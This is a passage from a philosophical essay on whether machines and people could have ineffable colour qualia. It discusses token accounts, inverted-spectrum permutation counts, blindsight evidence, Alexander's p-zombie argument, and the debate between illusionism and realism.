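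Moreover, only the wiring prevents the orchard machine's sensors from classifying the market machine's states, and an engineer could run a cable between the two. If the machines had different histories, their internal codes might have little in common, and the sensors' output might well mean nothing. But if the machines were duplicates, the sensors would presumably return C, and it would be strange to call that result meaningless.

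In slides from 2004, *What kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness?*, Sloman points out that a biologist can describe in English what a dancing bee communicates to other bees, but can't express it in English. In the same way, C can't be communicated to the engineer but isn't hidden from her, since she could describe everything about it without being able to use it herself.

Sloman and Chrisley also suggest that monitoring may be partly ineffable because the monitoring states are too complex and change too fast to show up fully in behaviour. This is the opposite of a gensym's problem, because the reporter would have too much to say. An engineer could still record the states through a faster connection, so they wouldn't be hidden.

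In a later paper, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) describe "revisionists", who accept many of the arguments against intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediate features of experience but still hold that qualia exist. According to Kvassay, Chrisley and Sloman consider themselves revisionists. This is consistent with their earlier argument if they reject only the traditional kind of privacy, which makes an experience inaccessible to any outsider.

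Kvassay thinks consciousness can't be reduced to anything else. He says Sloman and Chrisley have convinced him that intelligent machines could have qualia, but he prefers to call what they describe "proto-qualia". By this he means the structure and functions that lead to qualia if some irreducible consciousness is also present. If he is right, the engineer might know all about the proto-qualia in both machines and still not know whether their reds felt alike. This would be because consciousness is irreducible, rather than because the tokens are opaque.

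### Words with nothing to point at

*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* explains why the two machines can't match their signals by talking. It describes a machine in a closed room that gets all its information about the outside as patterns of signal lights. The machine can press a button to bring back an earlier pattern, and an extra light then shows that the pattern is recalled. The machine comes to treat the recalled pattern as an object in its own right, and the paper identifies this object with a quale.

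A recalled pattern is triggered from inside a machine, so the two machines have no shared external object to attach a word to, as they would with a rectangle. According to the paper, comparing a pain to the prick of a needle only relates one sensation to another. Two people can agree about the needle without having the same sensation.

But recalled patterns do have indirect outside causes. The orchard machine can talk about "what I get when I recall a strawberry", and the market machine can apply the same phrase to itself. They would then share a way of talking without knowing whether their patterns were alike. Rapaport quotes an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle" and nobody can look into anyone else's. People could use the word successfully even if the boxes held different things or nothing. Wittgenstein concludes that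 the thing in the box plays no part in the language.

*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* draws a stronger conclusion, that something nobody can describe objectively can't be reduced to anything physical. This doesn't follow, because two engineers can both attach probes to the market machine's memory and agree on names for the signals. The machines have no shared outside object that corresponds to the recalled pattern, but the pattern itself is a shared outside object for the engineers.

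According to the paper, one can also never determine whether two subjects have the same quale of red, although one might determine that both have qualia. One reason given is that descriptions of a sensation depend on the speaker's bodily structure. This does make the engineer's work harder if the machines have different designs, since one machine may have no part that corresponds to a given part of the other. But the difficulty is in deciding what to compare, and it doesn't arise for fruit sorters of the same design.

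### Counting the swaps that nobody would notice

Suppose each machine distinguishes six hues: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. An engineer reassigns the market machine's six tokens to the hues in a new order and changes its memory and words to match. How many of these arrangements would leave all its reports unchanged?

If the reporter can tell only whether two tokens are the same, all of them would. The engineer has six choices of token for red, five for orange, and so on, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 arrangements, including the original one. (She could do the same with the restricted predicates in Rey's language of thought.)

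Now suppose the reporter also receives the distance *d* between any two tokens, and that the distances stay with the tokens when she moves them. An arrangement *f* is then undetectable only if, for every pair of hues *x* and *y*,

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*)

A circle of hues can be laid out like a clock face, with red at 12, orange at 2, yellow at 4, green at 6, blue at 8 and purple at 10. The distance between two hues is the number of hours between them by the shorter route.

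| What the reporter receives | Undetectable arrangements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different only | 720 | Any token can stand for any hue |
| Distances on the clock face | 12 | Red can go to six places and orange to either side of it, which fixes the rest |
| Distances along a line, with equal gaps | 2 | The two end hues can only stay put or change places |
| Distances on the clock face, with red moved to 1 | 1 | Every hue now has a different set of distances |

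One of the twelve arrangements on the clock face swaps red with green, orange with yellow, and blue with purple. This keeps every distance the same, so the two machines could talk forever without discovering the swap. Similarly, Shlegeris's program concluded that other agents' colours might differ from its own.

Once red moves by one hour, any exchange of hues changes some report. Red and orange are then 1 hour apart, closer than any other pair, so they could only swap with each other or stay in place. They can't swap, because red is 3, 3, 5 and 5 hours from the other four hues, whereas orange is 2, 4, 4 and 6 hours from them. Yellow and blue must also stay in place, because yellow is the only hue 2 hours from orange and blue is the only one 6 hours away. Green and purple are both 4 hours from orange, but they can't swap because green is 5 hours from red and purple is 3.

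A lopsided structure also lets the machines say more. When the hues are evenly spaced, each has two others 2 hours away, two 4 hours away and one 6 hours away, so any description of red by its distances fits all six. Once red has moved to 1, the orchard machine can pick it out by its distances, as the woman with the post box could.

### Is human colour lopsided?

The inverted spectrum raises the same question about people. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces to John Locke, strawberries and ripe tomatoes give someone the experiences that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. In *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), Austen Clark points out that this swap could preserve every judgement of similarity only if the space of human colours were symmetrical, and he argues that it isn't.

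The strongest yellow looks closer to white than the strongest red does. At dawn, reds and greens become visible before yellows and blues. People can also tell red from green on some objects that are too small for them to tell yellow from blue. These differences would expose someone whose red and yellow were exchanged. But they wouldn't obviously expose an exchange of red and green, the usual example, because red and green become visible together at dawn and both remain visible at small sizes.

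Other differences between colours might reveal a swap. Oxford University Press' textbook essay *Essay 5.2 The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* notes that people treat pink, but not light green, as a distinct colour with special properties. A person with red and green exchanged would experience light green where others experience pink.

*Explaining Colour Phenomenology* tries to rule out every exchange. Red, yellow, green and blue look pure, while orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, so an undetectable exchange must replace pure hues with pure hues. If we place the four pure hues around a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, 4 × 2 = 8 arrangements preserve the distances between them. Warm hues must also stay warm and cool hues cool, which leaves only the original arrangement and one that exchanges red with yellow and green with blue. According to the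 paper, a further asymmetry apparently excludes this exchange, and Clark's evidence about yellow and white would count against it too.

The argument from warmth assumes that red *experiences* are warm. If people call red warm only because they have learned to associate it with fire, then someone with an inverted spectrum would have learned to call a different experience warm, and would describe red as everyone else does.

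*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* describes a method that looks for the best match between the colours in two sets of similarity judgements, without using the colours' names. When it compared people with red–green colour deficiency to people with typical colour vision, it matched only 7.53% of the colours correctly, even though the two groups' judgements had a fairly high correlation of 0.57. Small differences in structure can therefore prevent a correct match even when the judgements are similar overall.

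That makes it hard to identify my red with yours by its place in the structure, because even people with normal colour vision differ. Clark reports that if Otto and Sally each choose a green that looks neither yellowish nor bluish, Otto's choice may look bluish to Sally and hers yellowish to him. He compares this to noses, which are never exactly the same shape in two people but are easy to identify on any face. The comparison works well if the differences are small, but it gives no clear answer when a colour in one person's structure falls between two in another's.

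Even if every inversion were behaviorally detectable, it wouldn't follow that anyone can know whether inversions occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explains that "behaviorally detectable" means detectable in principle, and that the differences might be extremely subtle.

Critics also object to drawing philosophical conclusions from these asymmetries. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) argues that they depend on how human vision happens to work, whereas functionalists mean their theory to apply to any possible mind. A fruit sorter with evenly spaced hues would still have eleven undetectable exchanges, even if human color space is asymmetrical.

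*The scrambling theorem* (2006) claims to prove that any one-to-one scrambling of colours is logically possible, and that symmetries are irrelevant to the proof. This claim and the counts in the table might both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. For the fruit sorters, the counts for distances assume that the distances stay with the tokens. If the engineer also rewrites the list of distances so that each one belongs to the same pair of *hues* as before, all 720 arrangements are undetectable again, even with a lopsided structure.

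Clark would resist applying this to people. He says he can't conceive of orange without a reddish component, or of orange that resembles blue more than yellow. That is plausible for experiences of orange, but an opaque token has no reddish component. A token account therefore makes scrambling easy, but makes it harder to see why scrambling the tokens should matter.

### The part and the actor

Rapaport's comparison with numbers bears directly on this. He uses an example from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in which two children, Ernie and Johnny, learn different definitions of the numbers. Both start with the empty set, ∅, as 0. For Ernie, each number is the set of all the numbers before it, and for Johnny it is the set containing only the number just before it:

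Ernie's 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}

Johnny's 3 = {{{∅}}}

Ernie and Johnny agree on every sum but disagree about whether 1 is a member of 3, because Ernie's set for 3 contains 1 and Johnny's doesn't. The answer makes no difference to arithmetic. Rapaport concludes that both sets can play the role of 3 and that neither is what 3 really is. He makes the same distinction between the role of a quale and whatever fills it. Similarly, a part in *Hamlet* stays the same when another actor takes over.

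An audience would notice a new actor because it can see his face, but the fruit sorter's reporter receives only the equivalent of the actor's lines. If the engineer exchanges the tokens and rewrites the distances, she can check in the machine's memory that she has changed what fills each role, but it is much less clear that she has changed how anything looks to the machine.

Clark would say that she hasn't, because he thinks a sensation's place among the others makes it the sensation it is. He supports this with an experiment that Hans Wallach published in 1948. Wallach projected a disc of light surrounded by a ring, and found that brightening only the ring made the disc look darker. Two discs could look the same grey even when one reflected up to ten times as much light as the other, provided that the ratio of the disc's light to its ring's light was the same for both. The grey therefore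 depends on how the disc compares with its ring, even though it looks like a property of the disc alone.

This shows that something can seem intrinsic when its causes are relational, but not that the look of grey *consists* in relations to other looks. The evenly spaced clock face is also a problem for Clark's view, because all six of its hues have the same relations. If a sensation consisted only of relations, that machine's red would be the same as its green, yet the machine can tell them apart.

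Rapaport leaves room for a real difference. He suggests treating the role as a variable in a program and the filler as its value, so that two agents with inverted qualia have the same variables with different values. He illustrates this with two functions that follow the same rule from different starting points. If the rule is "add 1", and one starts at 0 and the other at 5, they reach 3 and 8 after three steps. A reporter that receives only the differences between values, rather than the values themselves, can't tell the functions apart, because the values at any two steps differ by the same amount in both.

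But not every change of filler can plausibly change a sensation. Many Lisp systems free up space by moving objects to new addresses while a program runs, and they update every reference so that `eq` gives the same answers as before. If a machine's sensation of red depended on the address of its token, the sensation would change whenever the system moved that token. Someone who identifies sensations with fillers has to say which physical differences count, and the machine's reports can't settle it.

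Rapaport says he is content not to know which objects the numbers are, but not content to be equally ignorant about qualia. He is sure that he has them, or in Wittgenstein's terms, that there is a beetle in his own box. Even if he knew which neurons filled the role of red in him, he still wouldn't know why he experiences their activity as red and not as the sound of a bell. Colours and sounds have different structures, so exchanging red with the sound of a bell would change what he said about both. That answers part of the puzzle, but it doesn't explain why he experiences either of them.

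## Opaque states that nobody calls sensations

People have many internal states whose basis they can't inspect, and they hardly ever call those states ineffable. If opacity were enough to make people report indescribable qualities, they should report them in these cases too.

### A key, a face, a word and a guess

A shop's database gives each customer a meaningless number as a key. The shop's program treats two orders with the same key as coming from the same person, but the key itself contains no information about that person. If a programmer adds a routine that explains the program's decisions, it will print something like "the keys match". A fair objection is that this program has no beliefs about its own states, so its failure to mention ineffable qualities proves little, but that objection is weaker against the human cases.

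A woman gets off a train and recognises a man she last saw at school thirty years ago. He has gone bald and put on weight, and she has no idea which features she recognised him by. If someone asks how she can tell, she says she just knows. She wouldn't be surprised if a psychologist told her she had relied on the distance between his eyes. The case isn't free of sensation, since she is looking at his face and may have a feeling of familiarity. But she doesn't think of his identity as an indescribable quality.

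A man is trying to remember the name of the instrument sailors use to measure the sun's height. He rejects "compass" and "telescope" at once, and accepts "sextant" as soon as somebody suggests it. His brain must contain something it can compare with each suggestion, much as `eq` compares gensyms, even though he can't retrieve the word from it. The state may be maddening, and may even have a feel of its own, but he doesn't conclude that the name is ineffable.

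Rey's theory also has to account for a fourth case, blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex. According to *Have I Been Touched?*, patients who say they saw nothing can still point to a light or tell which way it moved if an experimenter makes them guess. Researchers therefore have to show that patients do better than chance. *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate* counted patients as having blindsight if a score as high as theirs would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For 100 choices between two equally likely answers, the threshold would be 59 correct.

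Many patients with similar blindness can't do this. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* tested twelve people blind in half of their visual field. The patients guessed whether something was there and answered questions about emotion, gender and shape. Their scores ranged from 44% to 55%, and none differed significantly from chance.

A study by Garric and colleagues found patients in an even stranger position. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes how they tested seventeen people with damage to the visual part of the brain on one side. The patients had to detect and identify stimuli, and also rated their awareness on a five-point scale:

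1. I did not see anything.
2. I don't think I saw anything, but I'm not sure.
3. I felt something.
4. I saw something.
5. I clearly saw something and can identify it.

The researchers then measured how well the ratings separated trials with a target from trials without one. They used the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a target has a higher rating than one without, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the ratings carry no information. Four patients couldn't identify the stimulus but gave ratings that distinguished its presence from its absence better than chance. Three of the four were at chance when they had to detect it. The review calls this "blindsense", the reverse of blindsight.

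These four patients are close to what a token account describes, because something reached the reporter without any information about what the stimulus was. But they could choose from only five answers, so they couldn't have reported an indescribable quality. Patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* could answer more freely. The study tested eight people with blindness from brain damage. Four reported awareness in the blind part of their visual field on more than 10% of trials, and the other four on fewer than 10%. One said, "I could sense there was movement", and another was "confident about color but not shape". Both described poor information without much difficulty.

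Blindsight may not be a clear case of detection without sensation. A patient who must answer yes or no may say no after only a faint impression, and *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* mentions such response bias as an alternative explanation. *Seeing without Seeing?* tested a patient, GR, with a four-point scale that included "weak glimpse", meaning an impression that something was there but no idea what. Its subtitle describes GR's vision as degraded but conscious. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested a woman, SL, who had lost all of V1 on the left side, and concluded that different measures of awareness can give different results.

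People with healthy brains also underreport what they see. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* presents five studies of people who said they had not noticed something while paying attention to something else. As a group, they still had some sensitivity to its location, colour and shape, and they tended to deny awareness too readily. If blindsight patients do the same, some of them have faint sensations and say they are guessing. Blindsight would then no longer show that people can detect things without any sensation, but it would still be evidence that an opaque state is not enough to make someone report an ineffable quality.

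### Beliefs are opaque too

Chalmers raises a similar problem by comparing sensations with beliefs. Many explanations of why consciousness seems puzzling, including Drescher's gensyms, rely on what he calls introspective opacity, which means that people can't observe the physical mechanisms behind their own mental states. He thinks opacity may be part of the answer, but his belief that Canberra is in Australia is opaque too. He can't tell by introspection how his brain stores this belief, and he has no further evidence that he holds it. Yet the belief doesn't seem nonphysical the way an experience does. The processes in his computer don't seem nonphysical either, even though he might have no idea how they work.

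He concludes that something has to explain why a state goes from not seeming physical to seeming nonphysical. Ineffability involves a similar step, from not having a description of a state to thinking that no description is possible.

Chalmers can state the whole content of his belief in four words, and only its storage is hidden, so one could argue that beliefs aren't opaque in the relevant way. A person looking at a post box can also say "it's red", just as the woman at the station can say who the man is. But people feel that "red" leaves out what the colour is like, and she doesn't feel in the same way that the man's name leaves out how she recognised him. A token account has to add something that would explain this difference.

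### A nature of its own, and direct contact with it

The first candidate is a belief that the token has a nature of its own, like the axiom in Shlegeris's program that every colour has an absolute value. This belief would make a system report more than matches and differences. But a child with a wrapped present also believes that the thing inside has a nature of its own, and she says only that she doesn't know what it is, and wants someone to tell her. People who say that red is ineffable, by contrast, usually think they already know exactly what it looks like.

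Chalmers finds a version of this candidate promising. If the brain represents colours as simple qualities because this is efficient, introspection might represent experiences in the same way. But he thinks this has trouble explaining why people can accept fairly easily that tomatoes lack the simple quality they seem to have, yet find it much harder to accept the same about their experiences. If the brain invents a quality in both cases, one would expect people to give up both equally easily.

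A belief that one is in direct contact with the quality might explain the difference. Chalmers divides this sense of acquaintance into the feeling that our experiences are immediately present to us and the feeling that introspection reveals their full nature. The second is especially useful to a token account because it gives a reason to think that no description is possible.

Suppose the woman with the post box believes she is aware of everything there is to the look of red. She searches it for parts she could describe and finds none. Because she thinks nothing is hidden from her, she concludes that it has no parts and that nobody else could describe it any better. Without that belief, she could conclude only that she hadn't found a description.

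This also fits the contrasting cases. The child knows that the wrapping hides the present, and the man knows that he can't yet recall the word. The woman at the station doesn't think she is aware of everything that led her to recognise her old classmate. The blindsight patient thinks he is aware of nothing, so he has no quality to call indescribable.

The belief in direct contact needs its own explanation. Opacity might explain it if the reporter can't detect that anything is missing. People who read the words "Paris in the the springtime" often overlook the second "the". They get no sign that they skipped a word, so they think they have read the whole phrase. Similarly, a reporter that receives a token and no sign of the hidden processing might treat the token as all there is. The man with the missing word does get a sign that something is missing, so he keeps searching.

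A belief about Canberra also comes without any sign of the brain activity behind it, so the lack of a sign can't be sufficient either. It may matter only when the reporter also has nothing to describe. The comparison with reading is weak because readers see the second "the" and admit their mistake once somebody points it out, while learning about the neural activity behind red doesn't make anyone find that activity in the look of red. A token account can explain this difference on the grounds that the person still can't access the information, but it then also has to explain why the person still *feels* that nothing is hidden after learning that something is.

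### Colours on surfaces

Colours seem to lie on the surfaces of objects, as they did for McDermott's robot when it looked at the painting. When the woman at the station recognises her classmate, his identity doesn't seem to lie on the surface of his face. This difference helps explain why red seems to be part of the scene, while recognising someone seems more like reaching a conclusion.

But people don't always find an unexplained property ineffable when it seems to belong to a particular place. A strong chess player may see at a glance that a square is weak without being able to say why. The weakness seems to belong to the square, but she expects that a few minutes of analysis would explain it. Conversely, the smell of coffee doesn't cover a surface, yet it is one of the most popular examples of something that words can't convey. So placement on surfaces may contribute to the reports about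 colours, but it can't be what distinguishes sensations in general from other opaque states.

### Alexander's rose

The last candidate is a rich field of tokens, with a great deal of information arriving at once. Scott Alexander relies on this in his June 2025 essay *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025). He was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people would be extremely unlikely to talk about qualia if they didn't have them. Alexander tries to show that beings without experience would talk about qualia anyway.

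He starts with zombies that have every human ability, but he doesn't assume that they claim to have experiences, because he wants to derive that claim. Like people, they can report only some of their mental processing. For example, they might report only one "the" in the phrase about Paris because an earlier stage has corrected the phrase.

Alexander asks how a zombie that is shown a rose would explain why it said the rose was red. If it belongs to a tribe that knows no biology, it can't mention the cells in its eyes. It also can't say that its mouth simply moved, since it can tell deliberate speech from a spasm as well as people can. He concludes that it would say it had received some visual data and examined it.

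Alexander infers that the zombie's visual data form something like a two-dimensional grid. A sentence such as "there is a red rose" wouldn't be enough, because the zombie can draw the petals and the bend in the stem, which would take thousands of words to describe. He also concludes that each point in the grid must give the zombie an immediate, irreducible sense of its colour. A person shown a picture in which every point was a set of RGB numbers couldn't say what it depicted within 100 milliseconds. Yet people can take in an ordinary scene in that time, though the visual field has thousands of times as many points. He asks how the zombie's report of this sense of colour differs from saying that it experiences the redness of red.

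The inference from speed to irreducible colours doesn't work as it stands. People read printed numbers slowly because they have to recognise the digits and work out what they mean. That doesn't show that a visual system would be slow to process numbers in its own format. An ordinary high-definition screen has about two million pixels and refreshes 60 times a second, so its electronics handle about 12 million RGB colours in 100 milliseconds. The zombie's early visual system could do something similar and pass on the results. The time limit shows only that the reporter doesn't have to decode each point laboriously.

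Something can also arrive quickly and still have parts that the recipient can inspect. A fluent reader recognises the word "strawberry" at a glance but can spell it out afterwards. Alexander's argument yields an irreducible colour only if the reporter can't return to the token and find the numbers in it. Token accounts already assume this opacity, and the speed of vision doesn't establish it.

Even a large field of fast, opaque tokens might not lead to talk of mysterious redness. People see at once roughly how far away everything in a room is, without access to the comparisons between the two eyes' images that help them judge depth. They can describe the result in metres and rarely call it ineffable. Alexander's wording also makes the step from tokens to talk of mysterious redness look shorter than it is, because a token that gives the zombie an "intuitive sense" of a colour already sounds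 like an experience. If the token is only a code that the zombie's reporting system can't break down, the zombie might say that it just knows which parts of the rose are red.

A rich field helps explain why the zombie wouldn't say it was guessing. A patient who guesses which way a light moved has little more to report, but the zombie could count the petals, compare their shades and look again for details it had missed, so it would have good reason to treat its vision as a source of information it could consult. The fourth candidate therefore helps explain why people say they *see* red, but it is less useful for explaining why they say they can't describe it.

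It is also unclear how much visual guidance can occur without the reports. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes Helen, a monkey who seemed completely blind after a surgeon removed her V1. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. This required far more spatial information than a single guess would, but she couldn't tell anyone whether she saw the peanuts or merely knew where they were.

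Alexander admits that his argument confuses him. He still feels that a zombie with such a code wouldn't be experiencing the redness of red, but he can't say what it would be doing instead. He is also unsure which theory the argument supports. It supports epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects on the physical world, by explaining how people could talk about qualia that don't affect their speech. But it would still be a baffling coincidence that people both have qualia and say so. He thinks the argument may support illusionism more, but objects that illusionism doesn't explain why there seems to be somebody there to appreciate the redness. In *Open Thread 386*, he adds that a correspondent found a very similar argument in Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, which Alexander hadn't read.

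### What the reports show

Illusionists such as Frankish say that nothing else would need explaining if neuroscientists eventually found the right additions and could explain every report of an ineffable sensation. Frankish calls the task of explaining why people believe in qualia the illusion problem, and he thinks that solving it would dispose of the hard problem too. Similarly, the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, and once psychologists have explained why, there is no real change in its size left to explain.

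A realist will answer that the moon still *looks* larger, and that a theory of sensation has to explain how things look. Chalmers argues from pain that experiences exist, since people sometimes feel pain and nobody could if there were no experiences. He aims this at strong illusionism, which denies that experience exists. Weak illusionists say only that experience lacks some features it seems to have, such as being intrinsic. He thinks this doesn't solve the hard problem, because one can still ask why a pain without those features feels like anything.

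An illusionist can point out that illusionism predicts this response, since it implies that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not how obvious it seems. The illusionist replies that Chalmers has only a judgement that he is in pain. Each can explain what the other says, so repeating the exchange doesn't help.

The contrasting cases don't decide between realism and illusionism either. A realist can say that sighted people report colours and blindsight patients report guesses because only the sighted people have colour sensations, while an illusionist can say it is because only the sighted people's brains represent them as in direct contact with simple qualities. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, argues more generally that every main position on the hard problem can account for the reports, and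 that one can't tell which account is correct without already assuming a position.

White may be too pessimistic, because some discoveries would make one side less plausible. If people turned out to call sensations ineffable only because their culture had taught them to, realists would find it harder to treat those reports as evidence about sensations. If the reports depended closely on the same processes that let people see colours and feel injuries, that would at least fit the realist view. Irvine, who doesn't think there is a genuine hard problem, challenges realists to say how explaining the reports would bear on it.

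Realists can also accept a complete explanation that never mentions sensations. A physicist could in principle explain why people believe in tables by describing particles, light and brains, without using the word "table". This wouldn't show that there are no tables, because some of the particles make up a table. Chalmers suggests that consciousness might carry out the processing that a computational theory describes, as neurons do, without the theory mentioning either. An illusionist will ask what reason anyone has to believe in consciousness as well as neurons.

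Physicalists who believe in sensations can answer that nothing has to be added. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau defends the orthodox view that experiences are physical even though nobody could deduce them from a physical description. On that view, pain would be real and reports of it would be about a brain process. But a physicalist who accepts a token account still has to say which process is the sensation of red. If it is the detailed pattern of activity in the visual system, some blindsight patients may have sensations that they sincerely deny. If it is the token that reaches the reporter, those patients have no sensation to report, but it is harder to explain why red is a sensation and the shop's customer key isn't.
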